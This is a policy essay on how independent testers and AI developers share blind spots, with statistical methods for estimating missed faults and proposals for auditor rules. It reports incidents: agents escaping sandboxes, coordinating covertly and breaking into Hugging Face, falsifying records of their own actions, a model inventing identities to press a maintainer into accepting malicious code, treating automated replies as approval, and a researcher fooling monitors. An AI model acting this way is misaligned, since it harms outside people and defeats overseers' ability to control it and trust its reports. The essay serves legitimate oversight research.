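It makes sense to look for the worst dangers first, but the case for assigning another tester to them weakens as more testers look for them. In the earlier invented example, a second tester who works like the first finds only seven more of a model's 100 faults. In an area with 100 faults that nobody had examined, the same tester might find 80. If each of those 80 did a tenth as much damage as each of the seven, together they would slightly outweigh the seven, but if each did a thousandth as much, the seven would clearly matter more.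 Nobody has the numbers needed to work out the right balance, but sending every tester to the same area will rarely be the best choice.

The severity of these dangers also does little to justify any particular list of them. Someone could agree that only catastrophes matter and still think that the developers and METR have left out a way one could happen.

The third reply is that common definitions let people compare results. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's argument that standards "can create shared definitions of high-quality evidence". An attack that could kill 200 people would count as catastrophic under Anthropic's draft bill but falls well short of the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Two reports using these two definitions could both conclude that a model poses no such risk, but they would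 be ruling out different levels of harm.

That is a good reason to agree on definitions for known dangers. Developers and testers can still look for others, and METR's template tells developers to identify risks beyond the four. But a tester with five days will spend them on the tests that readers expect to see, and a search for unfamiliar dangers may produce nothing to report.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report and the incidents of July 2026

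METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, two months before agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, so the incident is a useful test of METR's threat model.

The central danger in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was a "rogue deployment", which METR defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active company investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

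METR based its assessment on benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies and a collection of incidents. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. The overreach included breaking out of sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers run agents) and using security flaws to reach the internet. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

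Much of this fits what happened in July, when hundreds of agents got around their isolation and attacked an outside company. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the plainest sense, but their actions were unauthorised. Anyone who had read the May report would have recognised the danger. The models that attacked real companies in Irregular's tests were also trying to complete a task, though some believed the targets were simulated.

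METR's reassurance about hiding applied only to a company that was actively investigating. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the agents had left their sandbox more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the records through an expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the escape. METR may have been right that the agents could not have survived a determined search, but they could do harm before one began. METR had warned that the companies' monitoring varied in quality and that someone could disable or fool it.

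The report's evidence also had a gap that METR shared with the developers. METR took its incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies, and cheating in its own tests. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's systems in January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, so it could not have told METR in the spring. A tester that relies on a developer's incident records will usually miss incidents the developer has not noticed.

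It is less clear whether METR overlooked the possibility of many agents acting together, since its definition refers to "a set of agents". *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a Secure AI Now newsletter article about the report, notes that METR also warned of "collusion" between AI monitors and the agents they watch. OpenAI's 2025 framework had listed a similar danger, a model colluding with the models that oversee it.

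A different threat is that agents meant to be isolated from each other find a way to communicate and divide up an attack. METR's summary describes no experiment on this, though METR may have run one that the summary leaves out. To test the monitoring at Anthropic, a METR researcher played the part of one AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The emphasis was on what an agent could do against its overseers, much more than on what hundreds of agents could do together.

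OpenAI's 2025 framework has the same emphasis and mostly describes what "a model" can do for an attacker or on its own. That could be a shared blind spot, or it could reflect how people used agents when OpenAI wrote the framework. Both organisations changed what they examined after July. METR's investigation of the break-in covered how the agents collaborated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes exercises in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries, or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

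## What outside testers found that developers had missed

Since 2025, outside testers have several times found faults that the developer had missed, so the two groups don't have exactly the same blind spots. A few such finds don't rule out overlapping blind spots, since even a tester who works just like the developer will sometimes succeed where the developer failed. Learning more from a find requires knowing whether the developer already knew about the fault, and whether the tester succeeded because of different people, a different method or simply more time.

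### Flaws in monitoring and in a product

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and report that it revealed several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring.

Three weeks of full-time attack by someone with inside access probably mattered more than a different way of thinking, since METR's staff have a lot in common with Anthropic's. Anthropic could have tested this by giving one of its own engineers the same time and instructions, then comparing the two lists of weaknesses. If the engineer had found most of what METR found, the benefit would have come from the time spent, and Anthropic could have got it without an outsider.

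In an earlier case, having different people seems to have mattered more. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US government's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI model itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The team included experts in both ordinary computer security and the security of AI agents. A team with only one of these skills might well have accepted the first conclusion.

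### Ten runs out of 122

The UK institute made a more alarming discovery in its July 2026 cyber evaluation, in which it deliberately gave the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute ran seven models on two simulated company networks, 122 times in total. The 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations mentioned earlier came from ten of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

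In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Most of the 19 actions were part of this one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that the first agent had left behind, so there were fewer than 19 separate faults.

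Anthropic already knew part of this, because a few days earlier it had discovered what Mythos 5 did during Irregular's tests. But the institute said it had not seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way before.

The institute found this behaviour by chance while evaluating hacking ability. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. If the agent had not used Tor, the institute might have scored the run and moved on to the next. It has since begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

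So the discovery depended heavily on luck and on security staff who were watching the network instead of the model's score. It also resulted partly from a mistaken assumption, which the institute shared with others, about the risk of open internet access. Such access had been common in these tests, and the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI notes that the instructions did name several systems as out of bounds. In some runs, a mistake in the agent's instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution.

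### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

The institute then used what it had learned from earlier incidents to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It simulated the internet so that Astra could not harm anyone, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

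OpenAI had also compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* includes the figures from that test.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model went beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |
| UK institute: model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |

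In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The company reported that Astra was also significantly less likely to take destructive actions while browsing or doing office work.

Both sets of results could be correct. A model may respect limits in ordinary work and ignore them when it gets stuck on a hard hacking task. According to the institute, the main weakness of its test is that Astra might have noticed the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

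The 29.2 per cent is also harder to interpret because Astra often requested permission before attacking, which Sol never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A clear refusal might have lowered the rate. But when the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

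OpenAI knew about contrary findings by launch, because it included them in Astra's system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model. Socket points out that the launch announcement left them out. But OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite, so this is the clearest case in which a different method led to a different conclusion.

According to *GPT-6 Astra сильнее других моделей OpenAI склонна к несанкционированным действиям*, a page on the Russian media platform МирТесен, the institute ran the simulations with Anthropic's tool Petri. If that is right, the institute found the behaviour by using new scenarios in a shared tool. This fits the earlier argument that borrowing a harness does less harm than borrowing the scenarios and the grader.

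The idea for the scenarios, however, came from attacks that had already happened. The institute warned that a full assessment must also detect failures that no earlier model has shown, and called this an "urgent and open technical question".

The institute's next big result showed that testers can misjudge models too. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished, while Sol always failed.

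This mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew, since the company had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September, but the confirmation was still useful because OpenAI had not built the target. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. A security company, SpecterOps, had helped to build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review its security design. A design review may not cover the settings of one router, so the centre did not necessarily overlook anything it was supposed to check. But the involvement of three expert organisations did not mean that each had checked everything.

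### Six days at OpenAI

Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI or an outside tester, was the first to report that its systems had been broken into. OpenAI later confirmed that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware of the attack while it was happening. METR and Redwood Research came in afterwards to explain the agents' behaviour.

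According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded instead that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, because the benchmark's creators had not realised that some of the programs could not be broken into by the specified route. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them.

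A company trying to prevent a repeat might guard its answer keys more carefully if it believed the first account, but that would not have helped with agents that already had the answers. If it believed the second, it would have more reason to check that its tasks can be solved. The UK institute had also led some agents to believe that their task had no permitted solution, so a developer and an outside tester had made similar mistakes in the same month.

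The investigators also found that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They saw clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they had. All the cases they noticed were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI already knew. The company was running its own investigation at the same time, and its researchers answered the outsiders' questions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. The two reports came out on the same day, and neither shows who made each finding first.

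More time helped the investigators. The original plan was for two days on site, from 29 to 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out that this left gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, of agents that had used the hidden message board where the attack was planned. Until then, Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote, they had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others, so a report written after two days could have misunderstood one of the main organisers.

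AI agents did much of the analysis for the three investigators. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators free use of the model, worth about $400,000. The investigators' agents produced well over a thousand pages, and Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying that their work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

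Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues worried that this made their account too charitable, and they could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. A rival company's model would not have been judging copies of itself, but Kohli's results suggest that it might have made many of the same mistakes. People working without AI could not have covered so much material in six days.

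OpenAI also limited what the investigators could discover. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that its agents had been using in training since May, and the continuing compromise of its own systems after 13 July. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI added the seventh. But METR had also asked in that post whether such behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it had arisen in training, and the investigation covered neither question. These were probably the most likely to lead to faults that nobody had thought of.

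The investigators wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

### Estimating what both sides missed

These discoveries show that developers' tests had gaps, but not how many faults the developer and the tester both missed. That number can be estimated with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to work out how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, they infer that the first catch was about a quarter of all the fish.

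Suppose a developer finds 40 faults in a model, and an outside tester finds 20, of which 16 are also on the developer's list. The developer had therefore caught 16 of the tester's 20, or 80 per cent. If it caught 80 per cent of all faults, and it caught 40, the total is

40 × 20 / 16 = 50

The two have found 44 different faults between them (40 + 20 − 16), so about six remain. With numbers this small, that estimate could be off by chance, and the true total could be anywhere from 44 to about 58.

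Now suppose the model has another 50 faults of a kind that neither side looks for. The true total is 100, and neither side has found 56 of them. The developer still finds 40, the tester still finds 20, and 16 still appear on both lists, so the estimate is still 50. The estimate covers only faults that each side had some chance of finding.

The estimate can be badly wrong even when both sides could find every fault. In the earlier example of two testers who use the same method, each finds 80 of 100 faults and both miss the same 13. Together they find 87, and 73 of those are on both lists. The estimate is then 80 × 80 / 73, or about 88, which suggests that only one fault remains when there are 13. The lists overlap so much because both testers find the same easy faults, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate even when it results from shared blind spots.

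A third tester would help somewhat. With three lists, a statistician can check whether two testers' lists overlap more than their overlap with the third would suggest, and correct for it. This works best if the third list comes from a very different source, such as incidents that victims reported. The method still cannot count faults that had no chance of appearing on any of the lists.

The method works much better for checking whether a set of records is complete. Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This is close to a recapture, with the board as one record and the transcripts as the other. The check would have missed agents that communicated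 only by other routes, though scans of the transcripts suggested that such routes carried only a small part of the traffic.

### The records it would take

To use capture-recapture on a model's faults, a developer and a tester would each have to list the faults they found, with dates, before seeing the other's list. Each would also have to record which version of the model they tested, for how long and for what kinds of fault. Someone with access to both lists would then have to match them. The public would need only three totals, none of which would help an attacker: the number of faults the developer found, the number the tester found and the number both found.

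It can be hard to decide whether testers and developers have found the same fault. In the UK institute's July test, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) dates the institute's disclosure to 4 August. A day later, OpenAI first disclosed that its own agents had used a hidden message board. These could count as the same fault, since agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to cooperate, or as two faults in different models. The choice changes the overlap between the lists of faults, and because the lists are so short, it could change the estimate a great deal.

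Keeping the lists separate is also hard when a tester relies on the developer for evidence. OpenAI selected and supplied the transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation, and METR got many of the incidents in its Frontier Risk Report from the companies. METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder. Those logs could serve as the developer's list, but the tester would still have to make its own before reading them.

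Of the cases described here, Anthropic's repeated searches of its own records after the breaches in Irregular's tests come closest to providing a published overlap. The first search found three of the four incidents. A later scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude's review of them found all four incidents and no others as serious. Comparing the two searches gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents.

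That is good evidence that the later scan could detect incidents of this kind, but weak evidence that there were no others, because the same company ran both searches and used its own AI to read the transcripts. Both searches could have missed a serious incident that left no obvious sign of internet access.

Developers' internal monitors might be a good place to try a proper comparison. In July 2026, UK AISI described early lessons from attacking the monitors of frontier AI companies. METR had attacked Anthropic's monitors in March. If both have attacked the same monitors, they could count the weaknesses that both found, and Anthropic could add how many its own staff had found first.

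## Rules and practices that could make testers' errors less alike

Nobody can measure how well a remedy works until developers and testers keep comparable lists of faults, but the invented example from earlier sections gives a sense of scale. A developer misses 20 of a model's 100 faults. A tester who uses the same method finds seven of those 20, so both miss 13. If the tester's misses were independent of the developer's, both would miss only four. A remedy for shared errors should bring the 13 down towards four, while a remedy for leniency can only ensure that the tester reports all seven faults it found.

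### Disclosure, recusal, rotation and cooling-off periods

American law makes some auditors and bank examiners wait before they take jobs at companies they audited or examined. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or a top finance officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. A senior examiner responsible for a bank may not take a paid job there for a year after leaving the regulator.

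Suppose an AI tester who hopes for a job at the developer keeps quiet about two of the seven faults. A cooling-off period that removed the temptation would get those two reported, but it would not reveal the 13 that both sides missed. The studies of rating analysts and patent examiners are reason enough to want such a rule. But it would burden junior staff, because most jobs in their field are at developers, and some would avoid testing altogether if it barred them from those jobs for a year. The banking rule limits this burden by covering only senior examiners, and only jobs at banks they were responsible for.

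Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles. Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods, but to protect the developer's secrets, since an embedded tester may learn things valuable to a rival. A rule written only to protect secrets would keep testers from joining a competitor but could still let the developer hire them the day they finished. To protect independence, the rule also has to keep testers from joining the company they tested. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so at least one developer has accepted that its testers need such rules.

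A waiting period for people who move from a developer to a tester could backfire. After a year, they would know less about the developer's current systems but would still hold much the same beliefs about which dangers matter.

Recusal suits these people better. American auditors who used to work for a client may not help audit its accounts for the period when they worked there, but they can work on other audits. An engineer who built a developer's monitoring system could likewise stay out of tests of that system and still help test the company's models. This would stop people from defending their own designs. However, a tester with three staff might lose its only expert on the subject.

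Rotation brings in fresh people, as when American audit firms replace the partner in charge of an audit after five years. The gain is small if the new tester has the same training as the last. In the example, adding a third person who uses the same method reduces the number of undiscovered faults only from 13 to ten. The new person also has to learn the system, which took METR and Redwood Research several visits to OpenAI. An overlap between the old and new teams would preserve some of that knowledge, but it would also pass on the old team's assumptions.

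Disclosure can help someone choose a second tester who differs from the first, though it doesn't find faults by itself. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. To identify shared blind spots, it would be more useful to know which harness and grader a tester used, where its tasks came from and who first described the danger it tested for. A tester could publish this in perhaps an hour, and a regulator could then see when two reports that found no problems relied on the same grader.

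### Adding people from other fields

A tester with two staff could hire two people who learned their methods at developers, or one of them and an outsider, such as a fraud investigator. The outsider will probably be worse at testing models. Suppose the outsider misses half of all faults but is equally likely to miss any of them. Suppose also that the two people work separately and that either can report a fault without the other's agreement.

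| Who tests after the developer | Faults that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| One person who works like the developer | 13 |
| Two people who work like the developer | 10 |
| One person who works like the developer, one outsider | 6.5 |
| The outsider alone | 10 |

The mixed pair does best, and it would still do slightly better than two insiders if the outsider missed three quarters of all faults.

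The last row is relevant to proposals to ban former developer staff from testing. A ban would remove the insider from the mixed pair, and the number of faults that everyone misses would rise from 6.5 to ten. If the outsider missed three quarters of the faults, that number would rise from about ten to 15. A blanket ban would also be impractical while the pool of experts is so small. A limit on the share of a team that may come from developers would keep both the outsider's benefit and the insider's skill.

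The calculation depends heavily on the two working separately. A fraud investigator working with machine learning researchers may drop a suspicion when someone explains that models don't work like that. The explanation may be right, which is why inexperienced testers need colleagues, but it may also be the shared assumption that causes the team to miss a fault. Each member could write down their findings before the team discusses them, though this takes more time and gives the team more false alarms to investigate.

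### A second harness and another company's grader

Different people can still make the same errors if they use the same tools. A fairly cheap way to check the harness is to keep using Inspect but rerun a random sample of tasks in other software. As with transcripts, a sample of 60 would very probably catch a bug that affected 5 per cent of the tasks. Models don't behave identically every time, so the tester would have to repeat the runs to tell a bug from chance. Someone would also have to maintain the second harness, though several testers could share the cost, or use a developer's internal harness if its code is separate from Inspect's.

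Replacing the grader with one from another developer is easy but probably disappointing. In a version of the earlier example, the developer misses ten faults because its grader cannot recognise them. Suppose that a second company's grader also fails to recognise a tenth of all faults, and that the two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.59, as Kohli found for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the earlier formula, both graders miss

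0.1² + 0.59 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.063

or about six faults in 100. The new grader therefore recovers about four of the ten, compared with nine if its errors were independent. The true correlation for safety grading could be higher or lower. Changing the supplier still has some value, because a developer's model no longer judges its own company's product. But a program that checks what an agent actually did, or a person who reads a random sample of the transcripts, is less likely to share the model's mistakes.

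### Keeping tasks and conclusions apart

Testers can also write their tasks without seeing the developer's. Most existing secrecy arrangements instead hide the tester's tasks from the developer. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a privately run safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, whose operators can replace old prompts with reserve sets. The newsletter also quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" under a new technique. In a confidential biosecurity benchmark, the secure part of the computation took just over a minute, so computing time need not be a serious obstacle.

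Keeping test questions secret is a good defence against a developer that trains its model to pass the test. It does little about shared blind spots, because secret questions can still come from the same threat model the developer used. To avoid that, the tester has to write its questions before reading the developer's safety documents. Some of this work will be wasted on dangers that the developer has already ruled out for good reasons. A tester with four days for the whole job has little time to waste, but it could write the questions before the model arrives.

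Independent tasks also make results harder to compare. A tester could run a small common set of tasks, so that readers can compare models, and spend the rest of its time on its own private tasks. It could use the common set to check whether the developer had reported its results correctly, and would be more likely to find something new with the private tasks.

In a blind re-analysis, a second team reads the same records without seeing the first team's conclusions or the developer's explanation. This could have helped after the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI and the outside investigators initially disagreed about why the agents had attacked. The investigators talked to OpenAI's researchers throughout, so their reading was not blind. A second reading can only correct mistakes of interpretation. It doubles the work, and it shows confidential material to more people, which developers will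 resist.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for auditors to see. This might give auditors information they would otherwise be refused, but it could also create a new shared error. If the developer's own model wrote the summary, the auditors would miss any problem the model failed to identify. To reduce that risk, they could ask to read a random sample of the originals under supervision, or have two quite different systems summarise the same material.

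### Letting someone else choose some of the questions

If neither the developer nor the tester has examined a danger, both miss all the faults connected with it, so the joint miss rate is 100 per cent. Adding a mediocre tester who finds 30 per cent of those faults lowers that rate to 70 per cent. In the example of a familiar danger, even a perfect second tester can lower the rate by only 20 percentage points.

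An outside body could set a fixed share of each tester's questions, say a fifth. Its members could be people who see harm after it happens, such as insurers, doctors, consumer advocates and accident investigators. Someone with testing experience would have to turn their worries into tasks. In a five-day test, these questions would take about a day and may well reveal no problems. The body would also have its own blind spots, which would affect every tester that used its questions, so its membership should change from time to time.

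OpenAI has published what it wants assessors to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles. One area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it manages the risks of some activity adequately. OpenAI says that each safety case must state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risks. A list of assumptions could be very useful to an outsider, and might, for example, have exposed the four-second assumption behind the 737 MAX. But the list can include only assumptions that somebody at the developer has noticed.

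OpenAI also expects several assessors to take different parts of a safety case, according to their expertise. The same number of people can then examine more of the case, but each part gets only one outside check. If the assessor of a part shares OpenAI's assumptions about it, no other assessor will be there to question them. A regulator would be wrong to count four such assessors as four checks on the same claim.

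### What laws and standards ask for

Legislators have mostly tried to make testers independent by regulating who may test and how often. The table covers the main texts. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the American ones, and Charnock and colleagues quote the relevant parts of the European code and the Illinois law.

| Text | What it asks for | Possible effect on shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, a voluntary standard | Disclosure of working conditions, including the time allowed for a test | More time makes it less tempting to borrow tasks |
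| EU Code of Practice | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" for model evaluations | Small, since developers and testers follow the code's list of risks |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | Small, since the auditor checks compliance with set duties |
| California SB 813 | State approval for bodies with expertise, independence and documented methods | Could reveal shared methods if officials compare the documents |
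| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Could support a record of job moves |
| Ohio HB 628, a bill | A voluntary licence for bodies independent of the AI industry, with rigorous methods | Could reduce shared careers |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill | An assessment every six months by bodies that the Department of Commerce licenses | Licensing rules could push testers towards the same methods |

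Illinois requires developers to "annually retain a third party", so each developer hires its own auditor. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is a useful check on broken promises, but a developer could leave a danger out of its framework and still pass if the law didn't require it to cover that danger.

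California's SB 813 comes closest to dealing with shared methods, because applicants must document how they evaluate AI. Officials could use those documents to check whether the approved bodies all rely on the same harness and graders. But the law doesn't require developers to get an evaluation, so approval may bring testers little work, and few may apply.

Ohio's bill would require independence from the AI industry. Depending on how officials read that phrase, it could exclude testers that take a developer's money, testers that employ the developer's former staff, or both. A strict reading would reduce shared habits but also exclude much expertise. Because the licence would be voluntary, unlicensed testers could continue to work as they do now.

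In these summaries, none of the American texts addresses whether a tester's methods or questions differ from the developer's. A requirement that they differ would be hard to put into law. An official can check a shareholding or a date of employment, but would need some of the expertise that is already scarce to judge whether two sets of hacking tasks are different enough. Even then, Knight and Leveson's results suggest that comparing the tasks might not settle the question. A rule could more easily require the tester to publish its sources, or to spend part of its time on tasks it wrote itself.

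Licensing can also make testers' methods more alike. If a single office in the Department of Commerce approved every tester, applicants would tend to copy the methods of those it had already approved. A separate federal draft would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has its own ways of testing models. The licensing office could partly avoid this uniformity by telling applicants how good their evidence must be and letting them choose the method.

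### Evaluators writing rules for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, is made up of evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, alongside many academics, though it notes that not every author endorses every claim. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, previously led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, according to MINT Research. He now runs AVERI, which he launched with this proposal as its founding framework.

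Evaluators know better than anyone how developers restrict their work, so they should have a say in the rules. But they gain from rules that require more testing, and may set standards they already meet. Shared judgement is a subtler problem, because testers with similar training will probably write their own methods into the standard, and later testers will then have to follow them.

Brundage and colleagues' proposals partly guard against auditors making the same errors. They want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of checking those a company has chosen, and to be free to change the scope when they find something unexpected. They also suggest that organisations work together when one lacks the necessary expertise. Their four categories of risk include addiction to AI and self-harm, which most developers' frameworks neglect. However, they want audits to follow a standard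 process and, where feasible, to be automated and reproducible. Automation makes audits cheaper and easier to compare, but it can also repeat the same mistake in every audit.

Charnock and colleagues focus on access, recommending that embedded testers have the same access as employees doing similar risk assessments and that developers give testers a specific reason for refusing any request. They also recommend that the assessment be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information under a narrow rule, but the tester would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

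These terms would mainly help a tester see faults and speak about them, while the freedom to choose criteria would affect what it looks for. The proposals are compatible, and a tester needs both. Four of the eight people who wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so where the two papers agree, they should not be counted as two independent opinions.

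### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will work on different things:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
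- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer study planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

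Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", but critics say the agreements fall far short. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research may speak freely only to staff on a list that OpenAI chooses, though it can suggest names. If anyone else contacts its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

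OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to talk to people who weren't on the list. It has good reasons to check who enters its offices and reads its code, but approving the team and the interviews affects more than security. OpenAI might prefer assessors whose work it knows and respects, and the employees it approves will probably be those who wrote the safety case. If the safety case relies on a mistaken assumption about how quickly supervisors respond to an alarm, a night-shift supervisor is the person most likely to know.

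Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, similarly told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". This is the best argument for more informal contact, although it applies only when the employee has noticed something the tester hasn't. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, argued that embedded auditing needs employee-level access, as opposed to auditors "being hired to do a specific job".

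The terms on publication are better than the terms on access. According to the text that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for cuts because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose that. These disclosure terms are quite close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Transluce has less freedom, because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

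The assessors' questions are harder to judge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a statement in which OpenAI hopes that the assessors' access will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Yet Apollo Research will assess four set claims, such as that training did not encourage subversion. Apollo has long specialised in studying subversion, so the claims probably reflect its own interests as well as OpenAI's. Transluce's task is the most promising for finding shared blind spots, because studying the coverage of a developer's tests requires asking what they leave out. Transluce has six weeks and will study only tests of alignment.

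In this first phase, nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though thezvi considers that check the main job of an embedded evaluator. Like the Illinois audit, it would catch broken commitments but not dangers that nobody had listed.

METR had published a proposal in October for a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive", so the public can see that the negotiation removed some of METR's questions. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Any tester could easily publish its questions before talking to the developer, so that readers can later compare them with those it was allowed to pursue.

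The four assessors also have ties to one another. Two co-founders of Apollo Research moved to Goodfire, and staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. The four therefore bring less variety than four unconnected assessors would, though Goodfire's method of looking inside the model is very different from reading what the model writes and could reveal faults that the others would miss. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars and that Goodfire turned it down.

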